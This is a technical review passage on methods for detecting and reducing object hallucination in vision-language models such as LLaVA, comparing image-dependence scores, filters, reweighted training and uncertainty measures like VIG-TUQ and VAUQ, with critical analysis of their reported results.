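Sun and colleagues used their classifier as a filter during generation. In one example, LLaVA's caption described a train and then several people standing near it. The filter dropped the sentence that introduced the people but kept the next one, which began "The people are scattered throughout the scene". Two other decoding methods produced captions of the same picture that also mention someone near the train, so the deleted sentence may have been partly true.

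They also let the model try alternative first tokens, so that a better sentence could replace a rejected one. The alternatives didn't vary enough because they followed the same template, so in practice the filter mostly removes content.

Stopping every caption early is a much cruder way to remove content, which makes it the natural comparison for the filter. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) reports results for ordinary LLaVA-1.5 captions with a limit of 512 tokens, which rarely cuts a caption short, and with a limit of 64. The table compares these results with the filter's. Object recall is the share of the annotated objects that the captions mention.

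| Captions | With a hallucination (CHAIRₛ) | Object recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 47.2% | 79.5% | 89 |
| Filter, mild threshold | 34.0% | 73.8% | 77 |
| Filter, strict threshold | 16.2% | 61.1% | 55 |
| Cut-off test, 512 tokens | 46.2% | 80.3% | 97 |
| Cut-off test, 64 tokens | 21.0% | 66.3% | 55 |

At the strict threshold, the filter removes about two thirds of the faulty captions, along with more than a third of the words and nearly a quarter of the correctly named objects. Shortening alone could explain much of the drop in faulty captions. In the cut-off test, CHAIRₛ fell by about 0.6 points for each word removed. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) reports a CHAIRₛ of 51.3, 36.5 and 28.0 percent for untreated captions averaging 84, 61 and 50 words, or about 0.7 points per word. At those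 rates, the 12 words removed at the mild threshold would account for 7 or 8 points of the 13-point drop in CHAIRₛ, and the 34 words removed at the strict threshold would account for 20 to 23 points of the 31-point drop.

Accounting for lost recall makes the comparison fairer, since a filter that deleted only false sentences would lose no correct objects. For each point of recall lost, the filter lowered CHAIRₛ by 2.3 points at the mild threshold and 1.7 at the strict one, while the 64-token limit lowered it by 1.8. Sun and colleagues report a CHAIRₛ of 22.2 percent and a recall of 66.3 percent at an intermediate threshold, almost exactly what the limit achieves without a classifier. The image samples differ, so a gap of a point or two means little, but only the mild threshold has a visible advantage over stopping early.

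A simple cut-off does so well because it uses position to detect errors, deleting the part of the caption that has the most. The same positional information made the imageless hidden state look strong. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) recommends always reporting recall and length beside CHAIR for this reason. Sun and colleagues report both, which makes the comparison possible.

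Other methods reduce hallucination with less loss of recall. *Less is More* (2024) retrained LLaVA-1.5 to end captions at better points, which reduced CHAIRₛ by 26.4 percent, lowered recall by 1.8, and did better than truncation. Wang and Lai's method removes single objects instead of sentences. It queries the model separately about whether each object is in the image, combines the answer with a classifier on hidden states, and has the model rewrite the caption from the rejected word onward. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reached the same CHAIRₛ as the strict filter, 16.2 percent, but with a recall of 71.7 percent instead of 61.1, and it shortened the captions by only 7 percent.

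Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may also penalize content that is true but predictable. "Grass" in the invented dog caption is an example. If most tokens with small changes in the training data are false, the classifier will learn to treat them all as likely false. CHAIR doesn't penalize the deletion of true content, and object recall captures it only for the 80 annotated categories.

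### Moving to another model

Each captioning model needs its own trained classifier, as Sun and colleagues note, because the numbers in a hidden state have no common meaning across models. The classifier also needs two passes for every token it checks, one with the image and one without.

*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) removes the second pass once the classifier is trained. The classifier is trained on hidden states from both the real image and a blank one, and for each correct answer it must give the real-image state higher confidence by a set margin. After training, it takes only the real-image state as input, so it runs no slower than an ordinary classifier. Training still requires correctness labels for each model. Wang and Lai train without labels, using only 100 to 200 unlabeled images to start, but they recommend a small labeled set for choosing the layers in each new model.

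Schwartz's detector avoids retraining by using separate models to write and check the text. It feeds the finished text and the image through a second model with 4 billion parameters and classifies each token from that model's hidden states. A single classifier handled texts from five different models. Combined with a much larger model acting as a judge, the detector placed sixth of 28 teams in English in a 2026 competition on marking hallucinated passages. Because the hidden states come from the second model, they reflect how well the text fits the image according to that model, but not how much the image influenced the model that wrote the text.

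## Counting hallucinated objects among image-dependent words

Shen and colleagues used a single number per token, whereas Sun and colleagues needed labeled examples to teach their classifier which changes in a hidden state go with a false word. Shen and colleagues sorted the words of 500 captions into groups by that number and counted the true and false objects in each group. They then retrained four models with extra weight on one group or another.

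### Three groups of tokens

If p is a token's probability with the clean image and p* its probability with a heavily noised copy, the score is

d = (p − p*) / max(p, p*)

Tokens with d of at least 0.25 are image-positive, those below −0.25 are image-negative, and the rest are image-invariant. At d = 0.25, the noise lowers the token's probability by a quarter.

If s is the basic counterfactual-effect score, then d equals 1 − e^(−s) when s is positive and e^s − 1 when s is negative. Both scores rank tokens in the same order, so they would have the same AUROC as detectors. They differ when summed or averaged, because a few very large log-ratios can dominate the result for s but not for d.

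In the invented dog caption, d is 0.94 for "dog", 0.95 for "leash", 0.10 for "grass" and 0.06 for "frisbee". The first two are image-positive and the last two are invariant, so each group has one true word and one false word.

Shen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 random MSCOCO images in detail. Invariant tokens held most of the hallucinated objects, but also most of the correct ones. Of the remaining objects, more were image-positive than image-negative, and most image-negative tokens were not objects. Shen and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more frequent in and around invariant tokens and come mainly from language generation rather than poor vision.

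The counts alone don't support that conclusion. Suppose a set of captions names 1,000 objects, 150 of them hallucinated, and 70 percent of both the hallucinated and the real objects are invariant. The invariant group then has 105 hallucinations among 700 objects, and the other groups together have 45 among 300. Both rates are 15 percent, so knowing an object's group would not help to tell whether it is real, even though most hallucinations are invariant. The useful comparison is between the groups' hallucination rates.

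In the same study, 14 percent of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B named were hallucinated. A detector that flagged every invariant object would flag more than half of the correct ones, so even if it caught every hallucination, fewer than one in four of the objects it flagged would be hallucinated.

A word piece can also be invariant even when the model uses the image. In one caption that mentions a "Nintendo Wii" console, only the first piece, "N", and the last word, "console", depended on the image. The pieces in between follow from "N", like the later pieces of the artist's name in the painting example.

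### Within three tokens

Shen and colleagues also found that about 95 percent of hallucinations lie within three tokens of an invariant token, while only about half lie within three tokens of an image-positive one. Whether this difference reflects a strong association depends on how common each kind of token is.

A window of three tokens on either side has seven positions, counting the word itself. If a share f of all tokens is invariant and these tokens are scattered at random, the chance that a window contains at least one is

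1 − (1 − f)⁷

This reaches 95 percent when f is only 0.35. Shen and colleagues report that the image has minimal influence on most generated tokens, and with f at 0.5 the chance is already 99 percent. By the same formula, half of all windows would contain an image-positive token if just 9 percent of tokens were image-positive. Neither figure requires any link between hallucination and dependence on the image. (Real invariant tokens come in runs, as in "Nintendo Wii", which lowers the figure expected by chance, so 95 percent isn't evidence of a negative link either.)

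Image-dependent tokens can be rare. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) counted 5.43 percent of generated tokens as visually grounded on one benchmark and 1.13 percent on another, though its measure differs from Shen and colleagues'.

The same paper found that the image's average effect on captions of MSCOCO pictures fell from 0.39 in the first half of the caption to 0.07 in the second for LLaVA, and from 1.13 to 0.41 for Shikra, another vision-language model. Hallucinations also become more common late in a caption, so a hallucinated word will tend to have more invariant neighbors than a correct word simply because it comes later. A fair test would take correct objects from the same part of the caption and count how many of them lie within three tokens of an invariant token.

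### Retraining with different weights

For retraining, Shen and colleagues scored the tokens of the training answers and changed how much each one counted in the loss. In the image-negative version, a token's raw weight w is −d if d is negative and 0 otherwise. In the image-positive version, w is d if d is positive and 0 otherwise. The final weight in an answer of T tokens is

weightₜ = T × e^(τwₜ) / Σ e^(τw)

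with τ set to 0.5. The reweighting begins halfway through training, once the model can use images reasonably well, and the marker that ends an answer never gets a weight below 1, because lower values affected the length of the captions.

These adjustments are mild. Suppose ten tokens in a 100-token answer have a d of −0.6 and the rest are at or above zero. The image-negative version gives the ten a weight of 1.30 and the other ninety a weight of 0.97. It gives "dog" and "of" the same weight if both have positive scores.

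The table gives CHAIRₛ and object recall, both in percent.

| Model and training examples | CHAIRₛ, plain | CHAIRₛ, image-positive | CHAIRₛ, image-negative | Recall, plain | Recall, image-positive | Recall, image-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, 23,000 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| LLaVA-7B, 150,000 | 57.0 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 77.6 |
| LLaVA-13B, 23,000 | 54.6 | 52.4 | 51.0 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 76.6 |
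| PaliGemma-3B, 23,000 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 47.8 | 76.3 | 79.1 | 74.4 |
| Bunny-8B, 71,000 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 40.4 | 74.4 | 75.9 | 73.5 |

Emphasizing image-negative tokens lowered CHAIRₛ in all five settings in the table, by 3.0 to 8.2 points, and in four further tests on models that were already instruction-tuned. In one of these tests, LLaVA-7B scored 42.4 percent, compared with 48.8 percent after the same extra training without weights. Recall fell in eight of the nine comparisons, so some of the improvement comes from naming fewer objects. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell by less than one point in four of those five settings.

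Emphasizing image-positive tokens increased recall in every setting, but hallucination, measured by CHAIRₛ, rose in two settings and fell in three. For LLaVA-7B, whether CHAIRₛ rose or fell depended on the training data. These results don't fully support the paper's summary that emphasizing these tokens increases both recall and hallucination.

Every result comes from a single training run. The CHAIRₛ figures are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images. At that size, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of images alone, so several of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Nine comparisons agree on the image-negative result, which makes it more convincing than any single row would.

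The largest gains are the most doubtful, because the plain model trained on 150,000 examples looks unusually bad. When Shen and colleagues removed a random tenth of its training data, CHAIRₛ fell from 57.0 to 52.8, and when they removed a random fifth, it fell to 50.4. The image-positive version's 52.2 is no real improvement on 52.8, though the image-negative version's 48.8 is still four points better. Both weighted versions also wrote captions about 5 percent shorter than the plain model's, which would by itself remove some errors.

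They also tried choosing the data to remove by its total dependence on the image. Removing the most dependent tenth lowered CHAIRₛ to 44.4, and removing the least dependent tenth lowered it to 49.2. When they removed a fifth, the order reversed, with 48.4 for the most dependent and 46.8 for the least. Since both ends did better than random removal, it is hard to say that either high or low dependence makes an example harmful. The weighting experiments, like those with M2K-VDG, lack a control with shuffled weights.

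The image-negative version is nearly the opposite of M2K-VDG, which gave more weight to tokens with a large effect in either direction and moved video answers closer to the references. The two findings are compatible because image-positive weighting made the captioning models name more of what was in the picture. That raises a score based on overlap with references, but CHAIR counts only the names of objects that aren't there.

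Shen and colleagues' grouping also helps explain a weakness of VCD, the decoding method that boosts tokens in proportion to their counterfactual-effect score. VCD raised CHAIRₛ in four of the five settings, even at the best of three noise levels. If each leading candidate for the next word is as likely without the image as with it, VCD's subtraction leaves their order unchanged. A near-zero score can therefore help a detector flag "frisbee", but it doesn't help VCD choose a different word.

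### Choosing the amount of noise

Which of the three groups a word falls into depends on how much noise the counterfactual image contains. Light noise leaves large objects recognizable, so "dog" scores close to zero even though the word comes from the picture. With heavy noise, a score close to zero is better evidence that the text alone was enough to predict the word. A detector using light noise would therefore raise more false alarms on the most visible objects and give high scores mainly to words that need fine detail, such as the text on a sign.

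Shen and colleagues varied the noise in the image-negative version. As expected, the scores were closer to zero at step 200 of the 1,000-step scale than at step 900.

| Model | Plain training | Step 200 | Intermediate | Step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, CHAIRₛ | 54.2 | 51.2 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
| PaliGemma-3B, CHAIRₛ | 51.0 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 47.8 |

It makes sense that only heavy noise made a difference for PaliGemma, because light noise gives scores near zero and therefore nearly equal weights, which amount to plain training. LLaVA improved by the same three points at step 200 as at step 900, although its weights at step 200 should have been much closer to equal. Either small differences in weight are enough for this model, or much of the three-point gain is variation between runs. Strengthening the weights also made little difference for LLaVA. Raising τ from 0.25 to 1.5 lowered PaliGemma's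 CHAIRₛ steadily from 49.8 to 44.4 but left LLaVA's between 51.2 and 52.2.

### Rewarding image-dependent words

Several methods from 2026 return to emphasizing image-dependent tokens, this time in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question about a picture, usually a mathematical diagram, and a program checks the final result of each. An answer that scores above the group's average gets a positive advantage, which makes the model more likely to write it again, and a worse one gets a negative advantage. Ordinarily, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, but the new methods vary it from token to token.

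Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the image. In place of a noisy picture, they block the model's attention to the image, because deleting the image tokens would shift the position of every later word. Computing the full divergence is expensive, so during training they estimate it from the generated token alone:

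r − 1 − log r

where r is the token's probability without the image divided by its probability with it. The estimate is never negative, and it can be larger for words that the image counts against. In the earlier example, the image raised "cat" from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowered "dog" from 0.9 to 0.1. The estimate is 1.3 if the model writes "cat" and 5.8 if it writes "dog". A detector that treated high values as a sign of support would trust the wrong word more.

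Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring What Matters*, keep the sign. Their support score is

c = 1 − p(token | altered image) / p(token | real image)

with the question and prefix the same in both runs. It equals Shen and colleagues' d when the image helps, but has no lower limit when the image hurts. "Cat" scores 0.89 and "dog" scores −8. Weighted by how often the model would write each word with the real image, these average to zero (0.9 × 0.89 − 0.1 × 8). The average log-ratio, by contrast, is never negative, so adding it to every token's advantage would tend to reward longer answers. Song and colleagues also show that their score pushes each word's logit up or down, on average, by the difference between its two probabilities. Here that is +0.8 for "cat" and −0.8 for "dog".

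The two methods treat misperceptions differently. If a model misreads an angle of 56 degrees as 70 and gets the wrong answer, the token "70" has a high score because the picture prompted it. Ye and colleagues multiply the advantage by a weight that grows with dependence, so the misread number gets a larger penalty than the words around it. Song and colleagues add a bonus for visual support, which makes the penalty on the misread number smaller. Their rule is better suited to errors in which the model ignored the picture.

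Studies have not agreed on the best counterfactual input either. Song and colleagues compared three against a baseline that averaged 46.1 percent accuracy on eight sets of problems. A plain gray image raised accuracy to 49.6 percent, while heavy pixel noise and randomly blacked-out patches each raised it to about 51.2 percent. In *VIG*, which rewards the drop in entropy that the image produces, removing the image completely worked better than masking half of it (64.9 percent against 63.0, with 62.9 for training without the reward). These results may not directly conflict, because the two studies use different scores and models, and a gray canvas is not the same as no image. Still, a detector's designer can't assume that the most complete removal is always best.

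### Finding visual words and finding false ones

Ye and colleagues ran two checks on their score, both with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the first, the model solved MathVerse problems that depend heavily on a diagram. They gave GPT-5 the diagram, the question and the model's answer, and asked it to mark visual anchors, the words that nobody could properly work out without seeing the image. Anchor tokens had a significantly higher average score than other tokens.

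This is good evidence that the score finds visual words, with two reservations. First, part of the difference may reflect the type of word. Anchors are things like numbers, shapes and spatial relations, while the other tokens include function words like "the" and "of", and Ye and colleagues found separately that nouns, verbs, adjectives and numerals score higher than other words. Comparing anchors with other content words would be a stricter test. Second, no human checked GPT-5's marks.

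The check doesn't test whether the words are true. A misread "70" counts as a visual anchor just as a correct "56" does, because neither can be deduced from the question.

In the second check, Ye and colleagues had the model describe 5,000 MSCOCO images and used CHAIR to label the objects it mentioned as correct or hallucinated. Hallucinated objects had a lower average score than correct ones, which supports the idea that they tend to depend less on the image. Articles and prepositions can't explain the difference, because both groups consist of object words. Unlike Shen and colleagues' counts, this check compares true words directly with false ones.

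But an average difference doesn't show how well the score would work as a detector, especially when a few tokens have very high values, as Ye and colleagues found on MathVerse. Suppose every hallucinated object and 90 percent of correct objects score 0.1, and the other 10 percent of correct objects score 3. The correct objects then average 0.39, almost four times the hallucinated average, but the AUROC is only 0.55. Ye and colleagues report only the averages. They also don't compare objects at the same point in a caption, so some of the difference may come from hallucinations appearing later.

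Song and colleagues suggest that tokens with negative support may be hallucinations that training should suppress, but they didn't test this against labels. Shen and colleagues' captions make the suggestion doubtful for objects, since few objects were image-negative and most hallucinated objects were invariant. Shen and colleagues also improved captions by retraining with more weight on image-negative tokens. This doesn't directly contradict the suggestion, because they weighted words in existing training answers, while Song and colleagues weight words that the model has just written.

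Better accuracy after training is only indirect evidence about the score, and the results are mixed. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 46.0 percent accuracy with Ye and colleagues' method and 43.8 percent with DAPO, a standard training algorithm. Song and colleagues' complete method gained about five points over DAPO in their own tests, but it also replays earlier successful answers and gives credit to words that lead up to image-dependent ones. Adding the support score alone to the replay raised the average from 48.9 to 49.2 percent.

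*PEAR* (2026) allows a comparison between the counterfactual score and negative log-likelihood, which it uses as a low-compute estimate of entropy. On the same 3-billion-parameter model, weighting tokens by their dependence on the image gave an average accuracy of 42.5 percent, compared with 41.3 for GRPO, a simpler standard algorithm. Giving extra weight to tokens with high negative log-likelihood gave 44.9, and combining the two signals gave 46.3. Negative log-likelihood, which needs only a single run, was therefore more useful than the counterfactual score, the reverse of the result in video dialogue. Words like "since" and "therefore" may explain this. They barely depend on the diagram, but they often come where the model has to choose its next step, so they matter more for solving a problem than for a short answer about a video.

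*PEAR* was more accurate on diagrams but did not reduce object hallucination. On POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is in a picture, it scored an F1 of 86.1 at both model sizes, slightly below GRPO's 86.6 and 86.8.

*VIG* gives the clearest evidence that rewarding dependence on the image does more than make a model more confident. A model trained with its reward scored 71.4 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 69.3 for ordinary training and 68.2 when the reward was replaced with one for low entropy in the run with the image. The gain over ordinary training was also larger on questions that the untrained model could not answer without the image (2.8 points) than on those it could (1.5 points). But the paper warns that a confidently hallucinated reading of an image can score as high as a correct one. The check on the final answer corrects for this only at the level of the whole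 answer.

Low scores are no better as a sign of error in this kind of text. The experimenters deleted half the sentences from the trained model's solutions and had it answer again from what was left. Deleting the lowest-scoring sentences reduced accuracy to 72.4 percent, against 80.8 for the highest-scoring ones. Many of the low-scoring sentences contained calculations. Once a solution has stated that the area is 10 and one side is 5, the next line needs no picture, and a detector would flag it even though it is correct. (The low-scoring sentences were also somewhat longer, which accounts for part of the damage.)

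After controlling for solution length and problem difficulty, the relationship between a solution's average score and its correctness was close to zero. Without those controls, across 1,740 problems, accuracy rose from 60.1 percent in the fifth of solutions with the lowest average scores to 91.7 percent in the fifth with the highest. The low-scoring solutions were also much longer, averaging 2,574 tokens compared with 200 for the high-scoring ones.

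## Weighting uncertainty by the effect of the image

Hoche and colleagues combine the same two kinds of signal as *PEAR*, but use them to judge finished answers to questions about images. Their method, VIG-TUQ (visual-grounded token uncertainty quantification), gives each answer one score, and a high score means the answer is probably wrong. VIG-TUQ is unrelated to *VIG*, the training reward for lower entropy.

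### The pilot on OKVQA

Hoche and colleagues first checked whether dependence on the image correlates with correct answers. They tested seven models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on OKVQA, whose questions about photographs require outside knowledge. After each model answered with the real image, they fed the same answer back through it with the image masked. They then measured how much the last token's hidden state changed direction at each layer, using the same cosine formula as Wang and Lai. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) had compared last-token states with and without the image in much the same way.

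In all seven models, the average distance was larger for confident answers than for uncertain ones, and for correct answers than for wrong ones. This fits the hypothesis in *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* that an unreliable answer's token probabilities change little when the relevant part of the image is removed.

The distance generally differed a little less between correct and wrong answers than between confident and uncertain ones, so it may be related to correctness mainly because confident answers are more often right. Comparing correct and wrong answers of equal confidence would show whether the distance helps predict correctness beyond what confidence already does, but Hoche and colleagues report only the group averages. Their summary chart may also exaggerate the separation, because it shows each model at the layer where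 the two groups differ most and then rescales the values.

### From token entropies to one score

The method has four steps:

1. Compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each token of the answer.
2. Run the same answer without the image, compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence at each token, and divide it by the total for the answer.
3. Take each token's attention to the image at one chosen layer of the original run, and divide that by its total too.
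4. Multiply each token's entropy by a weighted sum of its two shares, and add up the results.

As a formula, this is

score = Σₜ (a × divergence shareₜ + b × attention shareₜ) × entropyₜ

where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 5. Hoche and colleagues chose them, along with the layer, on labeled training examples for each model and dataset.

Suppose a model is given an image of a man holding a badminton racket and asked what he is holding, and it answers "a tennis racket". Suppose also that the model has only two candidates at each step, the word it wrote and one other.

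| Token | Probability with image | Probability without image | Entropy | Divergence | Share of divergence | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 2% | 20% |
| tennis | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.195 | 97% | 50% |
| racket | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.001 | under 1% | 30% |

The plain average of the three entropies is 0.32. Weighting by divergence gives 0.66, almost the entropy of "tennis" alone, and weighting by attention gives 0.41. With a and b both equal to 1, the score is 1.07, compared with 0.65 if every token had the same weight.

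Now suppose the model writes "tennis" mainly from its language prior, with a probability of 0.90 with the image and 0.88 without it. The divergence of "tennis" falls to 0.0005. Because the method divides each token's divergence by the total, "a" now gets 82 percent of the divergence weight, although the image hardly affects it either. With the same attention shares, the score is 0.43, compared with 1.07 for the first version, even though the answer is just as wrong.

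### Which errors the weights hide

The weights determine how much each token's uncertainty counts. Hoche and colleagues assume that words tied to the image are more likely to carry an answer's factual claims, and they state that the visual scores do not represent uncertainty. An uncertain word that depends on the image therefore raises the weighted score a lot, while a confident word supplied by the language prior adds little.

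In the invented dog caption, this weighting favors catching the misperception "leash", whereas the counterfactual effect alone would favor catching the prior-driven "frisbee". The weighting can also cause false alarms. If a model detects a couch but splits its probability between "couch" and "sofa", the word is both uncertain and dependent on the image.

The weights also can't help detect an error when the model is confident in every word. The shares always add up to 1, so the score is a + b times a weighted average of the entropies, and that average can't exceed the largest entropy. Confident misperceptions are plausible. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that vision-language models can answer confidently when the image itself is ambiguous.

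The normalization also removes the difference found in the pilot, where correct answers as a whole depended more on the image. VIG-TUQ only compares tokens within an answer, so doubling every divergence would leave the score unchanged. In a one-token answer, both shares are 1, so the method ranks such answers exactly as plain entropy does. Dropping the normalization would not be a good fix, because it would give higher uncertainty scores to answers that depended more on the image, which the pilot found were more often right.

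### Subtracting the image's effect instead

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, combine the signals in the opposite direction. Their score is

entropy with the image − α × (entropy with part of the image masked − entropy with the whole image)

averaged over the tokens of an answer. The term in brackets is the entropy difference from *VIG*, except that only part of the image is hidden. Suppose two answers both have an average entropy of 0.2, and masking raises the first to 1.0 but leaves the second unchanged. With α = 1, the first scores −0.6 and the second 0.2, so the second is more suspicious. This is how the method can catch a confident answer that comes from the language prior.

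Park and colleagues mask the image patches that the model attended to most. On questions with known evidence regions, this gave an AUROC of 0.778 with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.752 for a blank image and 0.733 for random masking. Masking the true evidence region gave 0.786, so attention was a good substitute for knowing the evidence region.

They also tested the parts separately on ViLP, which pairs each question with one picture that fits common knowledge and one that contradicts it. GPT-5 judged whether the answers were correct. The results are AUROCs.

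| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, fits | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fits | LLaVA-1.5-7B, contradicts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.832 | 0.684 | 0.484 | 0.445 |
| Image effect alone | 0.609 | 0.565 | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Both | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.601 |

When the picture contradicts common knowledge, entropy is slightly worse than guessing, while the image effect works fairly well. When the picture agrees with common knowledge, entropy is much better. Combining the two is useful because a deployed system wouldn't know which kind of picture it has, though the combination does worse than the image effect alone on pictures that contradict common knowledge.

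These results suggest that VIG-TUQ would have trouble with the contradicting pictures, since it can only redistribute the entropies. Neither paper tests the other's method, and the two use different datasets, so the methods can't be compared directly. Both would probably miss a confident misperception. In Park and colleagues' score, a low entropy that rises when the relevant region is removed indicates a reliable answer, and a confident misperception could show the same pattern.

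### Results on four datasets

Hoche and colleagues tested VIG-TUQ on OKVQA and three other datasets. VizWiz contains photographs taken by blind people, VQA-RAD contains radiology images, and AdVQA contains questions written to make question-answering models fail. They used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference answers.

The comparison includes two methods that use an additional language model. Claim-conditioned probability checks whether the other likely tokens would change the meaning, which should help with synonyms like "couch" and "sofa". Token-SAR gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the answer's meaning. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the seven models.

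| Method | OKVQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.639 | 0.615 |
| Entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.625 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.631 |
| Token-SAR | 0.591 | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.564 |
| Entropy weighted by divergence only | 0.628 | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.605 |
| Entropy weighted by attention only | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
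| VIG-TUQ (both weights) | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 |

VIG-TUQ's average gains over entropy are small, from 0.019 to 0.042, but it improves on entropy in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The smallest difference is 0.001, for Qwen3.5-2B on OKVQA. On AdVQA, VIG-TUQ only ties with claim-conditioned probability. Its largest average gain is on VQA-RAD, the smallest test set, where a single model's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.027 because there are only 500 questions.

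Most of the gain came from the attention weights. Averaged over the four datasets, the divergence weights alone raised the AUROC by 0.001, the attention weights alone by 0.023, and both together by 0.029. The divergence weights alone did worse than plain entropy in at least 10 of the 28 combinations. They helped more in some cases, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA-RAD, where they raised the AUROC from 0.603 to 0.670 and the tuned method did not use attention.

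Tuning also gave attention the larger weight in 22 of the 28 combinations, and gave the divergence a weight of zero in 8. So VIG-TUQ's results are mainly evidence for weighting entropy by attention, and only weak evidence for weighting it by the counterfactual effect.

Hoche and colleagues checked that the attention scores reflect something the model uses. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VQA-RAD, the average token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.687. Masking the 10% of image tokens with the highest attention scores reduced this to 0.569, while masking a random 10% reduced it to 0.629. This shows that the high-attention parts of the image matter to the model's probabilities, but not that the words with the most attention to the image are the ones that depend on it most.

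They also split each answer's tokens in half by visual score. Across models and datasets, the average entropy of the higher-scoring half predicted correctness better than that of the lower-scoring half. This held whether the score was the divergence or attention, so the divergence picks out useful tokens to some extent. Some of the difference may come from function words, whose entropy is a poor indicator of whether an answer is right. However, Token-SAR is also designed to discount unimportant words, and it did worse than plain entropy on all four datasets.

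VIG-TUQ's advantage varied with the model's architecture. Five of the seven models receive the image before the language model's first layer. Idefics-9B, which also receives image features at later layers, is the main exception to VIG-TUQ's lead over the other methods. Tuning gave the divergence no weight for this model on any dataset, and claim-conditioned probability beat VIG-TUQ on three of the four, with a large difference on AdVQA (0.663 to 0.617). VIG-TUQ's average gain over entropy was smallest, at 0.017, for Qwen3.5-2B, which Hoche and colleagues class separately as natively multimodal.

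Tuning accounts for part of the improvement. With one setting per model for all four datasets, the average gain over entropy falls from 0.029 to 0.023. The paper states that this gain exceeds the standard deviation for every model, but for Qwen3.5-2B the gain is 0.011 and the standard deviation is 0.015. Few labeled examples are needed, since 100 gave nearly the same results as 1,000 for the two models checked.

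### The visual score without the entropy

Hoche and colleagues do not test the visual score alone as a detector. Even the version that uses only the divergence multiplies it by entropy, and the pilot gives average distances, not an AUROC. The normalized score couldn't be used to detect wrong answers, because it adds up to 1 in every answer, but the unnormalized average divergence could, and the second run already provides it. Testing it alongside entropy would show whether the pilot's finding is useful for detection.

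Park and colleagues tested the image effect alone on whole answers. For individual words in captions, *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* compared its own visual score with entropy on 50 MSCOCO images. The visual score had an AUROC of 0.588 and entropy had 0.380. Entropy is informative when reversed, since flagging low-entropy tokens would give an AUROC of 0.620, slightly better than the visual score. The paper nevertheless concludes that uncertainty alone does not predict hallucination.

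If hallucinated words in captions have lower entropy than other words, multiplying by entropy would make them harder to find, but the sample is too small to rely on. A separate run on 100 images had only 115 hallucinated words among 9,397, and the visual score's AUROC was 0.574. All the remaining words were counted as grounded, presumably including articles and prepositions, so the comparison is not between true and false objects.

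VIG-TUQ has not been tested on detecting individual hallucinated tokens. Its labels show whether an answer is right, but not which word is wrong. Each token's weight multiplied by its entropy could serve as a hallucination score for that token, and the obvious next step would be to compare these scores with human annotations of captions.

### The cost of the second run

Hoche and colleagues describe the extra computation for VIG-TUQ as negligible and write that it reuses probabilities and attention weights from the original generation. The entropy and the attention shares do come from that generation, but the divergence also needs the next-token probabilities without the image, which require a second run.

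The second run adds fairly little time because forced decoding processes the whole answer in one pass, while generation needs a pass for each token. On OKVQA, generating and scoring an answer took an average of 1.01 seconds with entropy and 1.37 seconds with VIG-TUQ, or 36 percent longer. Claim-conditioned probability took 3.35 seconds. Kernel language entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, took 5.68 seconds but had a higher AUROC than VIG-TUQ on three of the four datasets.

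The increase ranges from 20 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 76 percent for idefics-9B. On idefics-9B, VIG-TUQ was slower than Token-SAR (1.20 seconds against 1.06), but the second run could be left out because the tuned method gives the divergence no weight. Using attention alone took 1.21 seconds on average across the models and kept about four fifths of the gain in AUROC.

These timings are for short answers, where the extra pass causes a larger relative slowdown. The number of extra passes stays constant as the output grows, as Park and colleagues note of their own method, so one more pass would add a much smaller share of the total time for a 90-token caption.

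## Checking one named object at a time

VIG-TUQ removes the whole image, which shows whether an answer depends on the picture but not which part it depends on. Two other detectors run a narrower test on each object that a text names. CADMP, introduced in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), hides the part of the image that the model attended to when it wrote the object's name. CounterVHD, introduced in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty* (Song, Qin and colleagues, 2026), leaves a medical scan unchanged and alters the claim, for example from "left kidney" to "right kidney".

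### Hiding what the model attended to

CADMP finds the region in the model's own attention weights. At each layer, it measures how the step that predicts the object's first token distributes its attention over the image patches. It then compares each layer with the one before:

Kᵢ = Σₓ pᵢ(x) log [ pᵢ(x) / pᵢ₋₁(x) ]

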